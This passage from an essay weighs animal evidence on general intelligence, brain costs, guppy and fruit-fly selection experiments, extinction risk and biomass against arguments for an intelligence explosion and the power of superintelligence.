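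The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on quantities and on understanding what a person was trying to do. They were slightly behind on cause and effect and on communication, and weakest on the spatial tasks. In the statistical model, a chimpanzee's odds of choosing correctly on the spatial tasks were about 4.5 times a raven's, and an orangutan's were about 2.5 times. The evidence that the gap differed between kinds of task was borderline (P = 0.059).

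Ravens live by finding hidden food, so it would be odd if they were poor at it. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the reward. They also cite a study in which four parrot species did no better than chance on any part of a similar set of tasks, although parrots had done very well in other research. A low score may therefore reflect a test that suits the species badly, which makes any ranking of species by test scores unreliable.

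The ancestors of ravens and mammals diverged about 300 million years ago, and ravens lack the layered cortex that supports complex thought in apes. Yet ravens and apes show broadly similar skills in tests. This is evidence against the idea that each species has its own unrelated set of abilities, although the comparison covers only abilities that researchers thought worth testing in apes.

Honeybees can learn a lot with a brain of about a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Penaherrera-Aguirre (2024) discusses experiments in which honeybees learned to associate a signal with a reward, to switch when the signals were reversed, and to solve negative patterning problems, in which either of two signals alone predicts a reward but the two together do not. A bee that simply adds up what it has learned about each signal will get these problems wrong. Bees that did well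 on one kind of learning also tended to do well on the others, and the experimenters speculated that a general ability might be a weak cause of this.

### A common factor within and between species

In people, the general intelligence factor, *g*, accounts for about half of the variation in performance on mental tests. Biologists have looked for a similar factor in other animals. Within a species, they ask whether the individuals with the best memories are also the best at using tools. Between species, they ask whether species with better memories are also better at using tools, on average.

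A single factor can explain differences in ability between groups of animals without explaining any of the differences within them. Suppose lemurs average 10 points on both memory and tool use, monkeys 20 and apes 30. One factor would explain those averages even if, within each group, animals with better memories were no better with tools. The supporters' comparisons of people with mice and gorillas depend on differences between species, whereas Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person depends on differences within our own.

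In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011), Reader, Hager and Laland reported evidence for a general intelligence factor across primate species. For dozens of species, they counted published reports of behaviour such as inventing new techniques, learning from others, using tools and deceiving rivals, and corrected for how much researchers had studied each species. Species with many reports of one kind of behaviour tended to have many of the others. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, argue that natural selection on primate intelligence acted mainly on such a factor. But these counts depend on what observers happened to see and publish, and counts for primates can't be used to place a raven or an octopus on the same scale. Direct tests have not always supported a general factor.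 In the study described in *A Modular Mind?*, macaques and baboons did a wide range of tasks, and a general factor could not explain the differences between species.

Within species, researchers have reported a common factor in monkeys, mice, dogs and some birds. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* reports that this factor typically accounts for around 40 per cent of the variation. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report evidence of a common factor in pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. However, a single factor was not enough to explain the results of one study of chimpanzees. A study of fish found three factors of about equal size, according to Woodley (2023), who criticises the study's conclusions.

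In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) warn that the usual statistical methods can produce a spurious general factor. They therefore examined the correlations between pairs of tasks. The average of 555 correlations was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they call relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

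An average of 0.185 sounds much weaker than a factor that explains 40 per cent of the variation, but the two figures are compatible. If every pair among n tasks has the same correlation r, the share of variation that the main factor explains is

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

| Average correlation | 3 tasks | 6 tasks | 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated tasks) | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.185 (animal average) | 46% | 32% | 27% |
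| 0.44 | 63% | 53% | 50% |

With only three tasks, the main factor explains a third of the variation even when the tasks have nothing in common. Small samples can raise that share, because some tasks will appear related by chance. According to *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, studies of this kind often test fewer than 20 animals. A share of 40 per cent can therefore mean little unless we know how many tasks and animals the study used.

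Poirier's average may also understate the true relationship, because noisy tests reduce correlations. If half the variation in each task's scores were noise, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true one of 0.37. But healthier or more curious animals may do better on every task without being more intelligent. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but treats it as only a statistical construct until other evidence links it to general intelligence.

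We could infer little about a single machine from even a strong general factor, *g*. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that *g* describes a pattern in a population, not how general any one member's abilities are. If every member were equally good at everything, the population would have no *g*, because there would be no differences for a factor to explain.

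### Speed and the upper limit

Some theorists define a single scale mathematically instead of looking for one in test results. Hutter uses a measure that gives every possible agent a score between 0 and 1 for its expected performance across all environments it might face, with simpler environments given more weight. This is one principled way to set the weights, but it still involves some choice, because an environment's simplicity depends partly on the language used to describe it. Simple environments are also not necessarily the ones that matter to people.

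The scale's maximum is a theoretical agent called AIXI, which would make the best possible decision in every situation, given unlimited computing power. No real computer could run it. An upper limit does not necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion, because there may be a lot of room for improvement below it. Hutter uses tic-tac-toe to illustrate how a limit can stop progress, since a perfect player cannot improve however fast it thinks. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but calculating it in full is far beyond any practical computer, so players can keep getting closer without reaching it.

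Even if a scale of intelligence has an upper limit, the consequences of moving up it may not be limited to the same degree. Hutter suggests that among highly intelligent agents, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or gains power. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the plan 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it completes the plan 90 per cent of the time, although its success rate on each step has risen by less than one percentage point.

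How far any limit lies above the human level therefore matters more than whether a limit exists. Kelly asks why the limit could not be at or just above the human level. Hutter cannot rule this out but doubts it, because he sees no good reason why humans should be near the top of even the biological range.

Hutter also separates intelligence from speed. If a simulated world and everyone in it ran a thousand times faster, its inhabitants would notice no change except that the world outside had slowed down. If only one inhabitant ran faster, it could think longer before each decision and would probably decide better. But it would receive no more information than before, so the benefit might level off. For similar reasons, Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power implausible, even with better algorithms. Eth and Davidson, by contrast, think better software alone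 could be enough.

### Why many dimensions do not rule out an explosion

Some minds can be compared even without a single scale. In the table of invented scores, Machine B surpasses the person at both tasks, so it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. A superintelligence would by definition rank above people in the same way, at least in practically every intellectual field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that such a system is unlikely, because machines work so differently from people that people will probably keep some advantages.

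Those advantages might not matter much. Even if ravens are better than people at remembering where they hid food, people can still cut down the trees where ravens nest. A machine could be worse than people at folding laundry or reading faces and still win a contest that depended on hacking. Human strengths would limit the machine's power only if it needed those strengths and could not get people to supply them.

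Kelly's argument about trade-offs is strongest when resources are fixed. With more resources, a design can improve in every respect at once. For example, a modern phone takes sharper photographs than the first digital cameras and calculates faster than the desktop computers of that period. Kelly accepts that machines as a group can beat a person at every physical task, although no single machine can. A group of specialised AI systems could surpass people in the same way, and the argument for an intelligence explosion does not require one mind that does everything.

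Chalmers's argument can also be restated in terms of design ability rather than general intelligence, since it requires only some capacity that grows as those who have it build successors. Evidence about *g* in animals has no bearing on this version. This version also partly avoids the problem of units, because developers can measure how much computing power their software needs to reach a given test result. If that amount halves, efficiency has doubled. But efficiency on a given test is narrower than design ability, which may itself consist of several skills, such as choosing research questions and interpreting experiments.

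The restated argument needs more support for its power claim. Chalmers recognises that an explosion in one ability might not spread to others, and the animal evidence gives little reason to assume it would. If two abilities correlate at 0.185, an individual three standard deviations above average in one (roughly the top one in 700) is on average only about half a standard deviation above average in the other. This is only an analogy, since a correlation among animals does not show what happens when an engineer improves a machine.

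Design ability has an advantage over most others because a system could use it to build other systems that were good at strategy or persuasion, even if those abilities did not naturally occur together. The designer would still have to find out whether its products worked, which is much easier for a program that breaks into computers than for one that negotiates with governments.

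## What larger brains cost and gain in living animals

Most species survive with very small brains. If greater intelligence helped every animal, natural selection should have produced it in almost all of them, so critics of the power claim infer that evolution favors intelligence only where it benefits the animal. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that a large brain is a waste in a stable, predictable environment, because the animal could use the same energy for growth and offspring.

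Large brains could also be rare because a species might lack the genetic variation that selection needs to produce better learners, however useful better learning would be. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* describes how biologists can test for this variation by breeding animals for learning ability. If the animals improve within a few dozen generations, the variation was already present, and whatever they lose as they improve is a trade-off of better learning.

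### The energy cost of a brain

An adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight and uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. Estimates of the energy share vary. Aiello, in *Brains and guts in human evolution*, gives 16 per cent for a 65-kilogram man, whose brain runs on about 15 watts, while *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives 20 to 25 per cent. All of these figures are well above the 3 to 4 per cent of resting energy that most mammals spend on the brain, and the roughly 8 per cent that monkeys and apes spend.

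The brain takes its largest share of the body's energy in childhood. According to *Early life adversity jointly regulates body-mass index and working memory development*, that share peaks at roughly 66 per cent around the age of four or five, when children also gain weight most slowly. An older estimate for a five-year-old is 44 per cent. Either way, human children seem to grow slowly partly because their brains use so much of the available energy.

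A species cannot easily avoid this energy demand by evolving a differently built brain. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent. A brain with twice as many neurons therefore uses about twice as much energy. Large animals face a further problem, because a brain's energy use rises faster with its size than a body's does. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, a brain that becomes 100 times larger needs about 50 times as much energy, whereas a body that becomes 100 times larger needs only a little over 30 times as much. If an animal grew a hundredfold without changing its proportions, the share of its energy budget used by its brain would rise by more than half.

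Besides using more energy, larger brains may make birth more dangerous. Kawecki mentions the speculation that the large heads of human babies are a major reason for difficult births, which killed many mothers and infants before modern medicine.

### Smaller guts, less fat or more help

Despite their large brains, humans use no more energy at rest than an average mammal of the same weight. The rest of the body must therefore use less energy to make up for the brain. In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that this reduction came from the gut, an idea known as the expensive-tissue hypothesis.

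The brain, heart, kidneys, liver and gut together make up 7 per cent of a person's weight but use 68 per cent of the resting energy. Aiello argues that, of the other four organs, only the gut could shrink enough to free the energy for a larger brain. The heart and kidneys have to match the size of the body, and the liver has to keep the brain supplied with glucose. But the gut can be small if an animal eats rich, easily digested food.

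In a 65-kilogram person, the brain is about 850 grams heavier than expected for a primate of that size, and the gut is about 780 grams lighter. Brain tissue uses 11.2 watts per kilogram and gut tissue 12.2, so the larger brain uses about 9.5 watts more than expected and the smaller gut saves about the same amount. Muscle uses so little energy at rest that a person would have to replace 19 kilograms of it with tissue that used none to save as much.

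Aiello and Wheeler also compared 18 other primate species and found that those with relatively large brains tended to have relatively small guts (a correlation of −0.69). Aiello concludes that a better diet made larger brains possible. Something else, such as life in larger groups, may have made them useful.

Ana Navarrete and two co-workers at the University of Zurich challenged the hypothesis in 2011. Navarrete spent more than two years dissecting mammals of 100 species, 23 of them primates, and weighing their organs. National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains?* reports that she found no connection between a mammal's relative brain size and its relative gut size, but that species with larger brains tended to have less body fat. Navarrete suggested that fat and intelligence are two ways of surviving a food shortage, since an animal can either live off its reserves or find something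 else to eat.

But the new data did not settle what happened in human evolution. Aiello and Wheeler replied that they were explaining the human energy budget and had never claimed that all mammals met the energy needs of larger brains in the same way. Among Navarrete's 23 primates, species with larger brains also had larger guts, which contradicts the expensive-tissue hypothesis, but the link between large brains and low body fat also disappeared. Humans do not fit that link either, since fat makes up 14 to 26 per cent of a healthy adult's weight and only 3 to 10 per cent of a chimpanzee's. Karin Isler, who led the study, suspected that some of the primate measurements were misleading, because lemurs and other small-brained primates can store fat in unusual places such as their tails.

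Navarrete and her co-workers think that humans met the energy demands of a larger brain in several ways at once, including richer and cooked food, slower growth, more efficient walking and food sharing. Isler emphasizes help with children. Medical Xpress (2011) reports that an ape mother gets no help and can raise only one offspring every five to eight years, whereas human mothers have help and can have children more often. If Isler is right, cooperation helped make the large human brain possible, so the history of human success cannot clearly show what a large brain can do alone.

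### Guppies bred for brain size

Comparisons between species cannot show whether a larger brain causes better learning, because species differ in so many other ways. A team led by the biologist Alexander Kotrschal therefore bred guppies, small tropical fish that give birth to live young, for larger and smaller brains. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the procedure:

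1. The team set up three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs each.
2. Each pair produced at least two broods. The researchers then killed the parents and weighed their brains, which nobody can do in a living fish.
3. For each parent, they calculated how much heavier or lighter the brain was than expected for a fish of that length, and added the two figures for each pair.
4. They bred one line from the offspring of the quarter of pairs with the highest totals and another from the offspring of the quarter with the lowest.
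5. In each later generation, they used the offspring of the 30 most extreme pairs.

Brain size responded quickly to selection. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. The difference grew to 13.6 per cent in the fourth generation and 15.4 per cent in the fifth, when the large-brained fish also had about 12 per cent more neurons.

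Kotrschal and his co-workers reported the first results in *Artificial selection on relative brain size in the guppy reveals costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Large-brained females did better on a test of learning which number of symbols signalled food. But the large-brained lines had smaller guts, especially in males, and produced about a fifth fewer young in their first brood. The smaller guts fit the expensive-tissue hypothesis, but they do not show that the same trade-off occurred in human ancestors.

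The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the experiment showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Later tests gave mixed results. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) had males find their way through a maze to a female, because males are hard to motivate with food. Large-brained males learned the route faster. But in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, members of the same team tested 96 females from the seventh generation, repeatedly switching which choice brought a reward, and brain size did not predict what strategies the fish used to learn. A larger brain therefore helps guppies with some learning tasks, but there is no good evidence that it helps with all of them.

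Better learning in an aquarium does not necessarily help a fish survive. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal and colleagues put large-brained and small-brained guppies together in six artificial streams with pike cichlids, which eat guppies in the wild, and counted the survivors every week for five months. Large-brained females had a 13.5 per cent higher survival rate than small-brained ones. Brain size had no detectable effect on male survival. The researchers suggested that large-brained males were also more colourful, which made them easier for the predators to see.

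Whether a larger brain benefits a guppy thus depends on where it lives. In a stream without predators, a large-brained female may have fewer young without surviving any better. Even with predators, a 13.5 per cent gain in survival would not quite make up for a 19 per cent loss of offspring, because 1.135 × 0.81 is about 0.92. This comparison is rough, because the team counted only the first brood and a survival advantage matters more the longer the fish could otherwise live.

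### Fruit flies bred for learning

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002), Frederic Mery and Kawecki selected directly for learning, without measuring brains. Female flies could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For three hours, one of the two contained quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. The researchers then offered fresh jelly of both flavours without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter therefore left more descendants. The researchers alternated the bitter flavour between generations, so that flies could not succeed by evolving a fixed preference for one fruit.

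Mery and Kawecki trained one group of flies to avoid pineapple and another to avoid orange, then measured learning as the difference in the share of eggs each group laid on orange. If the first group laid 70 per cent of its eggs there and the second laid 40 per cent, the learning score would be 0.3. A score of 0 means no learning, and the maximum is 1. The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within about two dozen generations of the 51-generation experiment, all the selected populations showed clear learning. They also remembered for longer than unselected flies, which lost most of their response within an hour.

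Besides learning better about fruit flavours, the selected flies were better at learning to avoid an odour that had come with violent shaking, and they remembered it better a day later. This suggests that selection improved a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant experiences. Both tests required the flies to link a smell with something bad, so the results do not show whether other abilities improved.

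Flies selected for better learning survived less well as larvae when food was scarce. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) could not tell selected and unselected larvae apart, so they made each kind compete with a white-eyed strain in vials with too little food. Unselected flies made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their vials, or about four for every white-eyed fly. Selected flies made up only about 55 per cent, or 1.2 for every white-eyed fly. If competition in the wild were as severe, better learning would have to roughly triple the number of offspring an adult fly left to make up for the lower survival of larvae.

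Selected flies also aged faster. Lifespan was 15 per cent shorter in selected females than in unselected ones, and 10 per cent shorter in males. Kawecki considers this less important, because wild flies rarely live long enough to grow old. When the flies were young and had plenty of food, he found no difference between the two groups in survival to adulthood, body size or number of eggs.

The same trade-offs appeared in reverse when researchers selected for other traits. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well when young, although the difference disappeared with age. Flies bred to survive on very poor food also became worse learners, according to *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008). But two experiments found no link between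 learning ability and resistance to the parasites that attack fly larvae.

These results mostly support the view that costs, rather than a lack of genetic variation, keep flies from learning better. One exception is an attempt, reported by Kawecki, to breed flies for avoiding an odour linked with shaking, which had no effect. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports another, in which flies were selected for learning in a small maze.

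The experiments are also limited as evidence about high intelligence. Natural selection does not favor changes that reduce fitness now, even if they would lead to larger gains later. If the first small improvements in intelligence do more harm than good, a species never reaches the level at which intelligence might be very beneficial. These drawbacks explain why flies have not become cleverer, but a much cleverer fly might still have done well.

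### Survival in the wild and in new places

The benefits of larger brains are easier to see in birds. In *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (2007), Daniel Sol and his co-workers compared adult death rates across more than 200 species and found lower rates in those with larger brains for their body size. They interpreted this as support for the "cognitive buffer" hypothesis that large brains protect animals by helping them respond flexibly to new or changing conditions.

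This hypothesis implies that large brains should help most in unfamiliar surroundings. As Kawecki points out, learning can keep a population alive in a place its genes have not prepared it for, which gives natural selection time to adapt it. People have tested this inadvertently by releasing animals around the world. In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005), Sol and his co-workers studied more than 600 introductions of birds. Species with relatively large brains were more likely to establish themselves. They also tended to invent new ways of feeding more often than other species did, which suggests that flexible behaviour was the reason.

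Mammals showed the same pattern. *Brain size predicts the success of mammal species introduced into novel environments* (2008), also by Sol and his co-workers, covers more than 400 introductions. Brain size still predicted success after they accounted for the number of animals released and the range of habitats each species could use.

Introductions are better evidence than ordinary comparisons, because the animals had to cope with a change they had not chosen. They are still not proper experiments, since people decided which species to release and where. Their outcome also falls far short of what the power claim requires, because a bird that establishes itself on a new continent has found food and avoided predators but has not gained control over the other species.

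### When a useful trait endangers a species

In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (2016), Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and his co-workers found that species with relatively large brains are more vulnerable to extinction, even though lower mortality for individuals might be expected to protect them. They examined 474 living mammal species with a statistical method that separates direct effects from those that work through other traits. Mammals with relatively large brains have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters, and these traits go with a higher risk of extinction. The researchers found no direct effect of brain size on risk in mammals as a whole, but among primates they also found a direct link between larger brains and higher risk.

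Klotz treats this finding as evidence that what helps an individual can harm its lineage. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that some animals in a species are born with larger brains, live longer and breed more slowly than the rest.

| | Smaller brain | Larger brain |
|---|---|---|
| Adults that survive each year | 80% | 90% |
| Young per adult each year, with plenty of food | 0.4 | 0.25 |
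| Average adult life | 5 years | 10 years |
| Young per adult over a lifetime, with plenty of food | 2 | 2.5 |
| Fastest possible population growth | 20% a year | 15% a year |
| Fastest growth if hunters kill 15% a year | +2% a year | −2% a year |

In a crowded habitat, food shortages reduce breeding. If they reduce it by the same proportion for both types, the larger-brained animals still leave 25 per cent more young over their lives, so they gradually replace the others. Larger brains have therefore raised fitness, but they have also lowered the species' maximum growth rate from 20 per cent a year to 15. If hunters then kill 15 per cent of the animals every year, the new population halves about every 30 years, whereas a population of the old type could have maintained its numbers.

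The result changes if larger brains help animals avoid the hunters. If hunters killed only 10 per cent of the larger-brained animals a year, the population could still grow by up to 3.5 per cent a year. Slow breeding endangers a species only when a threat kills more animals than the species can replace, even with its better survival. Intelligence may or may not help against that threat.

This may help explain why the fossil evidence shows the opposite pattern. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (2022), by Jacob Dembitzer and his co-workers, compared 50 mammal species that died out within roughly the last hundred thousand years with 291 surviving relatives. During that period, many of the largest species disappeared and human hunters spread across the world. For their body size, the survivors had brains 53 per cent larger on average. Large brains may have helped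 animals learn to avoid humans, a dangerous new predator. The most vulnerable species would then have died out long ago. The survivors now face firearms and habitat loss, against which the same abilities may be much less useful.

There is some evidence from birds that the benefit of flexible behaviour depends on the kind of threat. For *Behavioural plasticity is associated with reduced extinction risk in birds* (2020), Simon Ducatez and his co-workers collected more than 3,800 reports of wild birds obtaining food in new ways. Species with more reported innovations had a lower risk of extinction and were more likely to have stable or growing populations. The advantage came mainly from a greater tolerance of habitat change. For example, a bird that learns to feed in gardens can manage without a forest. Innovative birds were no safer from overhunting.

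### What comparisons between species cannot show

None of these comparisons can establish that brain size itself made the difference. Body size is an alternative explanation, because large mammals breed slowly, need a lot of space and provide more meat, so they would be at greater risk even if their brains had no effect. Researchers try to remove the influence of body size by using relative brain size, but then their results depend on accurate body weights, which they have to estimate for extinct species. If expected brain size rises with body weight to the power of 0.75, overestimating an extinct animal's weight by 20 per cent makes its brain seem 13 per cent smaller for its body than it really was. Dembitzer and his co-workers would have had to overestimate the weights by about 76 per cent to produce the whole difference they found, so such errors are unlikely to be the full explanation.

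Hunting is harder to rule out. People hunt some animals for meat, horns or ivory and kill others because they damage crops, and these choices can correlate with brain size for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Most of the large mammals in Africa had also lived alongside human hunters for far longer than those in Australia and the Americas, where extinctions were especially severe. If brain size also differed between continents, the benefit of a long history with hunters could be mistaken for a benefit of large brains.

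A long life may also favour a large brain, rather than a large brain prolonging life, because an animal that lives for decades has more time to benefit from what it learns. Bird species with larger brains live longer, but in experiments, flies bred for better learning died sooner, and larger brains improved survival in female guppies but not in males. We therefore cannot infer from a pattern across species what would happen if one species became more intelligent.

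Related species are also not independent evidence. Parrots, for example, tend to have large brains and long lives. If they inherited both traits from one ancestor, counting a hundred parrot species as a hundred separate cases would exaggerate the evidence. Modern studies correct for shared ancestry, but they cannot remove the effect of every other trait that related species inherited along with a large brain.

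Most extinction risk today comes from people, so studies of living species largely measure how well animals cope with humans. Rats have far smaller brains than gorillas, but they breed quickly, eat almost anything and thrive in cities, while gorillas are endangered. This counts against the idea that more intelligence always makes a species safer. It does not refute Bostrom's comparison, in which gorillas are at risk because humans are more intelligent. But it suggests that when a species lives beside a much more powerful one, its breeding habits and diet can matter more than its own intelligence.

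## Whether intelligence helps lineages last

Larger brains can help individual animals survive but make their species slower to recover from losses. Klotz argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence, the flexible kind that people have, helps a lineage last for millions of years. The oldest lineages are simple ones, studies of mass extinctions do not list cognition among the traits that helped species survive, and humans make up a negligible share of living matter. He also argues that intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens the existence of the species that has it.

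He uses lineage persistence as his main measure because it applies to every organism and does not favour intelligent ones in advance. People tend to judge species by their technology and influence over the environment, but he suggests that a cheetah might judge them by speed.

### How long lineages last

Klotz compares our own species with some of the oldest lineages.

| Lineage | Time it has existed |
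|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria | 2.7 to 3.5 billion years |
| Nautiloids | about 500 million years |
| Horseshoe crabs | over 450 million years |
| Sharks | over 400 million years |
| Crocodilians | about 250 million years |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years |

The last row is a single species, while the others are groups. None of the four living species of horseshoe crab is anywhere near 450 million years old. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus puts the average lifespan of a mammal species at about 1 to 10 million years, which is a fairer standard for humans. If we compare groups instead, the vertebrates, which include humans, are about as old as the nautiloids.

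A group of species lasts longer than most of its members because it survives as long as any one of them does. If each of ten species has an even chance of lasting ten million years, and their risks are independent, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one will. The genus *Homo* lacks this protection because *Homo sapiens* is its only surviving species.

Human-like intelligence also appeared too recently for its record to show whether it helps lineages last. If the risk of extinction stays constant, a species with an average lifespan of 1 million years has a 74 per cent chance of surviving its first 300,000 years, and one with an average of 10 million years has a 97 per cent chance. Human survival so far is therefore compatible with either average. Klotz agrees that the record is too short and says that another 100 million years would begin to count as meaningful evidence.

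He also concedes that his examples suffer from survivorship bias. Suppose 1,000 simple lineages each had an average lifespan of 100 million years. About 11 of them would last 450 million years by luck alone, and picking only those 11 would make simplicity look remarkably safe. Because there is only one lineage of human-like intelligence to compare, the longest-lived lineage would almost certainly be a simple one even if both kinds faced the same risk.

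The oldest lineages show that an organism can persist without intelligence, especially where conditions hardly change. Klotz mentions sulphur bacteria whose form has barely changed in about 2.3 billion years. Dornhaus makes the same point with bees. Some cactus bees feed from a single species of cactus and recognise its flowers without learning, so they waste little time and make few mistakes. Bumblebees have to learn how each kind of flower works, but they can live in more places and probably cope better with change, so which lineage lasts longer depends on what happens to the cactus.

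### What mass extinctions test

An asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76 per cent of species, including every dinosaur except the birds. In the studies that Klotz cites, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Small generalists also did best 252 million years ago, when about 81 per cent of marine species disappeared. Across many extinctions, a wide geographic range was the most consistent advantage. Mammals survived the asteroid impact with modest brains and evolved larger ones afterwards, as they spread into habitats the dinosaurs had left empty.

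Klotz considers it significant that researchers do not mention intelligence as a factor in survival. But they can find that a trait made no difference only if they measured it. Much of this research uses marine animals such as clams and snails, because shells fossilise well, and comparing clams with each other cannot tell us much about the value of intelligence.

Intelligence could also have helped species survive through the traits that researchers did measure. Dornhaus notes that animals with varied diets and habitats tend to rely more on learning. If some species survived because they could learn to eat unfamiliar food, researchers who recorded only diet would attribute their survival to diet. But animals with large brains also often have large bodies and need a lot of energy, which could cancel out any benefit of intelligence in a crisis.

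Birds allow a more direct test because they were the only dinosaurs to survive the end-Cretaceous extinction. *Bird neurocranial and body mass evolution across the end-Cretaceous mass extinction* (Torres, Norell and Clarke, 2021) describes a nearly complete skull, about 70 million years old, of the bird *Ichthyornis*. According to UT Jackson School of Geosciences' *Bird Brains Left Other Dinosaurs Behind* (2021), *Ichthyornis* lived in what is now Kansas, had a beak tip and a mouth full of teeth, and died out in the same extinction as the other dinosaurs. A bird's skull fits tightly around its brain, so the researchers could reconstruct the brain's shape from X-ray scans.

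Living birds have an enlarged cerebrum, and their optic lobes, which process vision, lie beneath it. *Ichthyornis* had neither feature, and its brain was shaped more like that of *Archaeopteryx*, which lived about 80 million years earlier. Torres and colleagues therefore suggest that the larger, reshaped brain of living birds, or the better senses that came with it, may help explain why their ancestors survived.

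The fossil also counts against some rival explanations. *Ichthyornis* died out even though it seems to have had at least part of the flexible palate that most living birds have, while the ancestors of ostriches survived without one. Torres and colleagues also found no sign that living birds descend from unusually small ancestors. That result is weak because their estimate of the common ancestor's weight ranged from 2.4 to 10.9 kilograms depending on which fossils they included.

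The evidence for brain shape has limits too. Crushing had destroyed parts of the fossil's braincase, and all living birds descend from a few surviving lineages, so any trait they inherited from those survivors will appear linked to survival. *Cerebavis*, a bird that lived 93 million years ago, already had a brain shaped much like a modern one, but nobody knows how closely it was related to living birds. The new shape may also have improved eyesight or flight more than problem-solving. The crushed fossil makes brain shape a candidate explanation for the birds' survival, contrary to what Klotz's list of survival traits suggests, but it does not show that intelligence saved them.

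No animal in any past mass extinction could have foreseen the disaster or tried to prevent it. Klotz accepts that a more advanced intelligence might do better, but he calls this speculative. In the one trial so far, in 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was roughly 10 kilometres wide, which would give it more than 200,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. People can therefore change the orbit of a small asteroid, but they could not yet be sure of deflecting one that large.

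### Biomass as a measure of success

Klotz proposes biomass, the total mass of living things, as an alternative measure, and concludes that general intelligence is one of the least successful strategies in the history of life. The figures come from *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), which combined hundreds of studies to estimate the carbon in every major group of organisms.

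| Group | Billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| All animals | 2 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Antarctic krill (one species) | 0.05 |
| All wild mammals | 0.007 |

Humans contain about 60 million tonnes of carbon, or one part in 9,000 of the total biomass of 550 billion tonnes. But this again compares one species with whole kingdoms. Biologists have described about a million insect species, and if those species shared the entire biomass of land arthropods equally, each would contain about 200 tonnes of carbon. By this measure, humans are exceptionally successful for a single species, although krill do nearly as well without anything like human intelligence.

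Humans make up about 36 per cent of mammal biomass, livestock 60 per cent and wild mammals 4 per cent. This imbalance is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science, wild mammals have since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while people and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million.

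Estimates for earlier periods are much less certain. Bar-On and colleagues calculate that the total mass of mammals is roughly four times what it was before the large extinctions of the last 50,000 years. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* questions their low starting figure. If wild herbivores were once more abundant, people have increased the total by less than Bar-On and colleagues calculate and have displaced more wild animals.

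Livestock also show why biomass is a poor measure of a species' control over other life. Farm animals outweigh people, but people decide how many of them live, where they live and when they die. Plants outweigh people several thousand times, yet Bar-On and colleagues cite estimates that total plant biomass has roughly halved since before human civilisation.

Dornhaus accepts the size of the human impact but doubts that intelligence is the main cause. She credits domesticated plants and animals first, then cooperation and culture. She also points out that microbes have changed the planet. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, causing a mass extinction among organisms that could not tolerate it. But the power claim concerns the ability to steer events. Cyanobacteria had no aim in producing oxygen and could not have stopped, whereas farmers can switch crops when they find that one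 is failing.

### Threats of a species' own making

People can now destroy themselves in several ways, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Klotz argues that such dangers follow from general intelligence itself, because the understanding that lets a species change its environment also lets it cause damage it cannot predict or contain. People took about 290,000 years to invent agriculture and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. He observes that horseshoe crabs have existed for 450 million years without endangering themselves.

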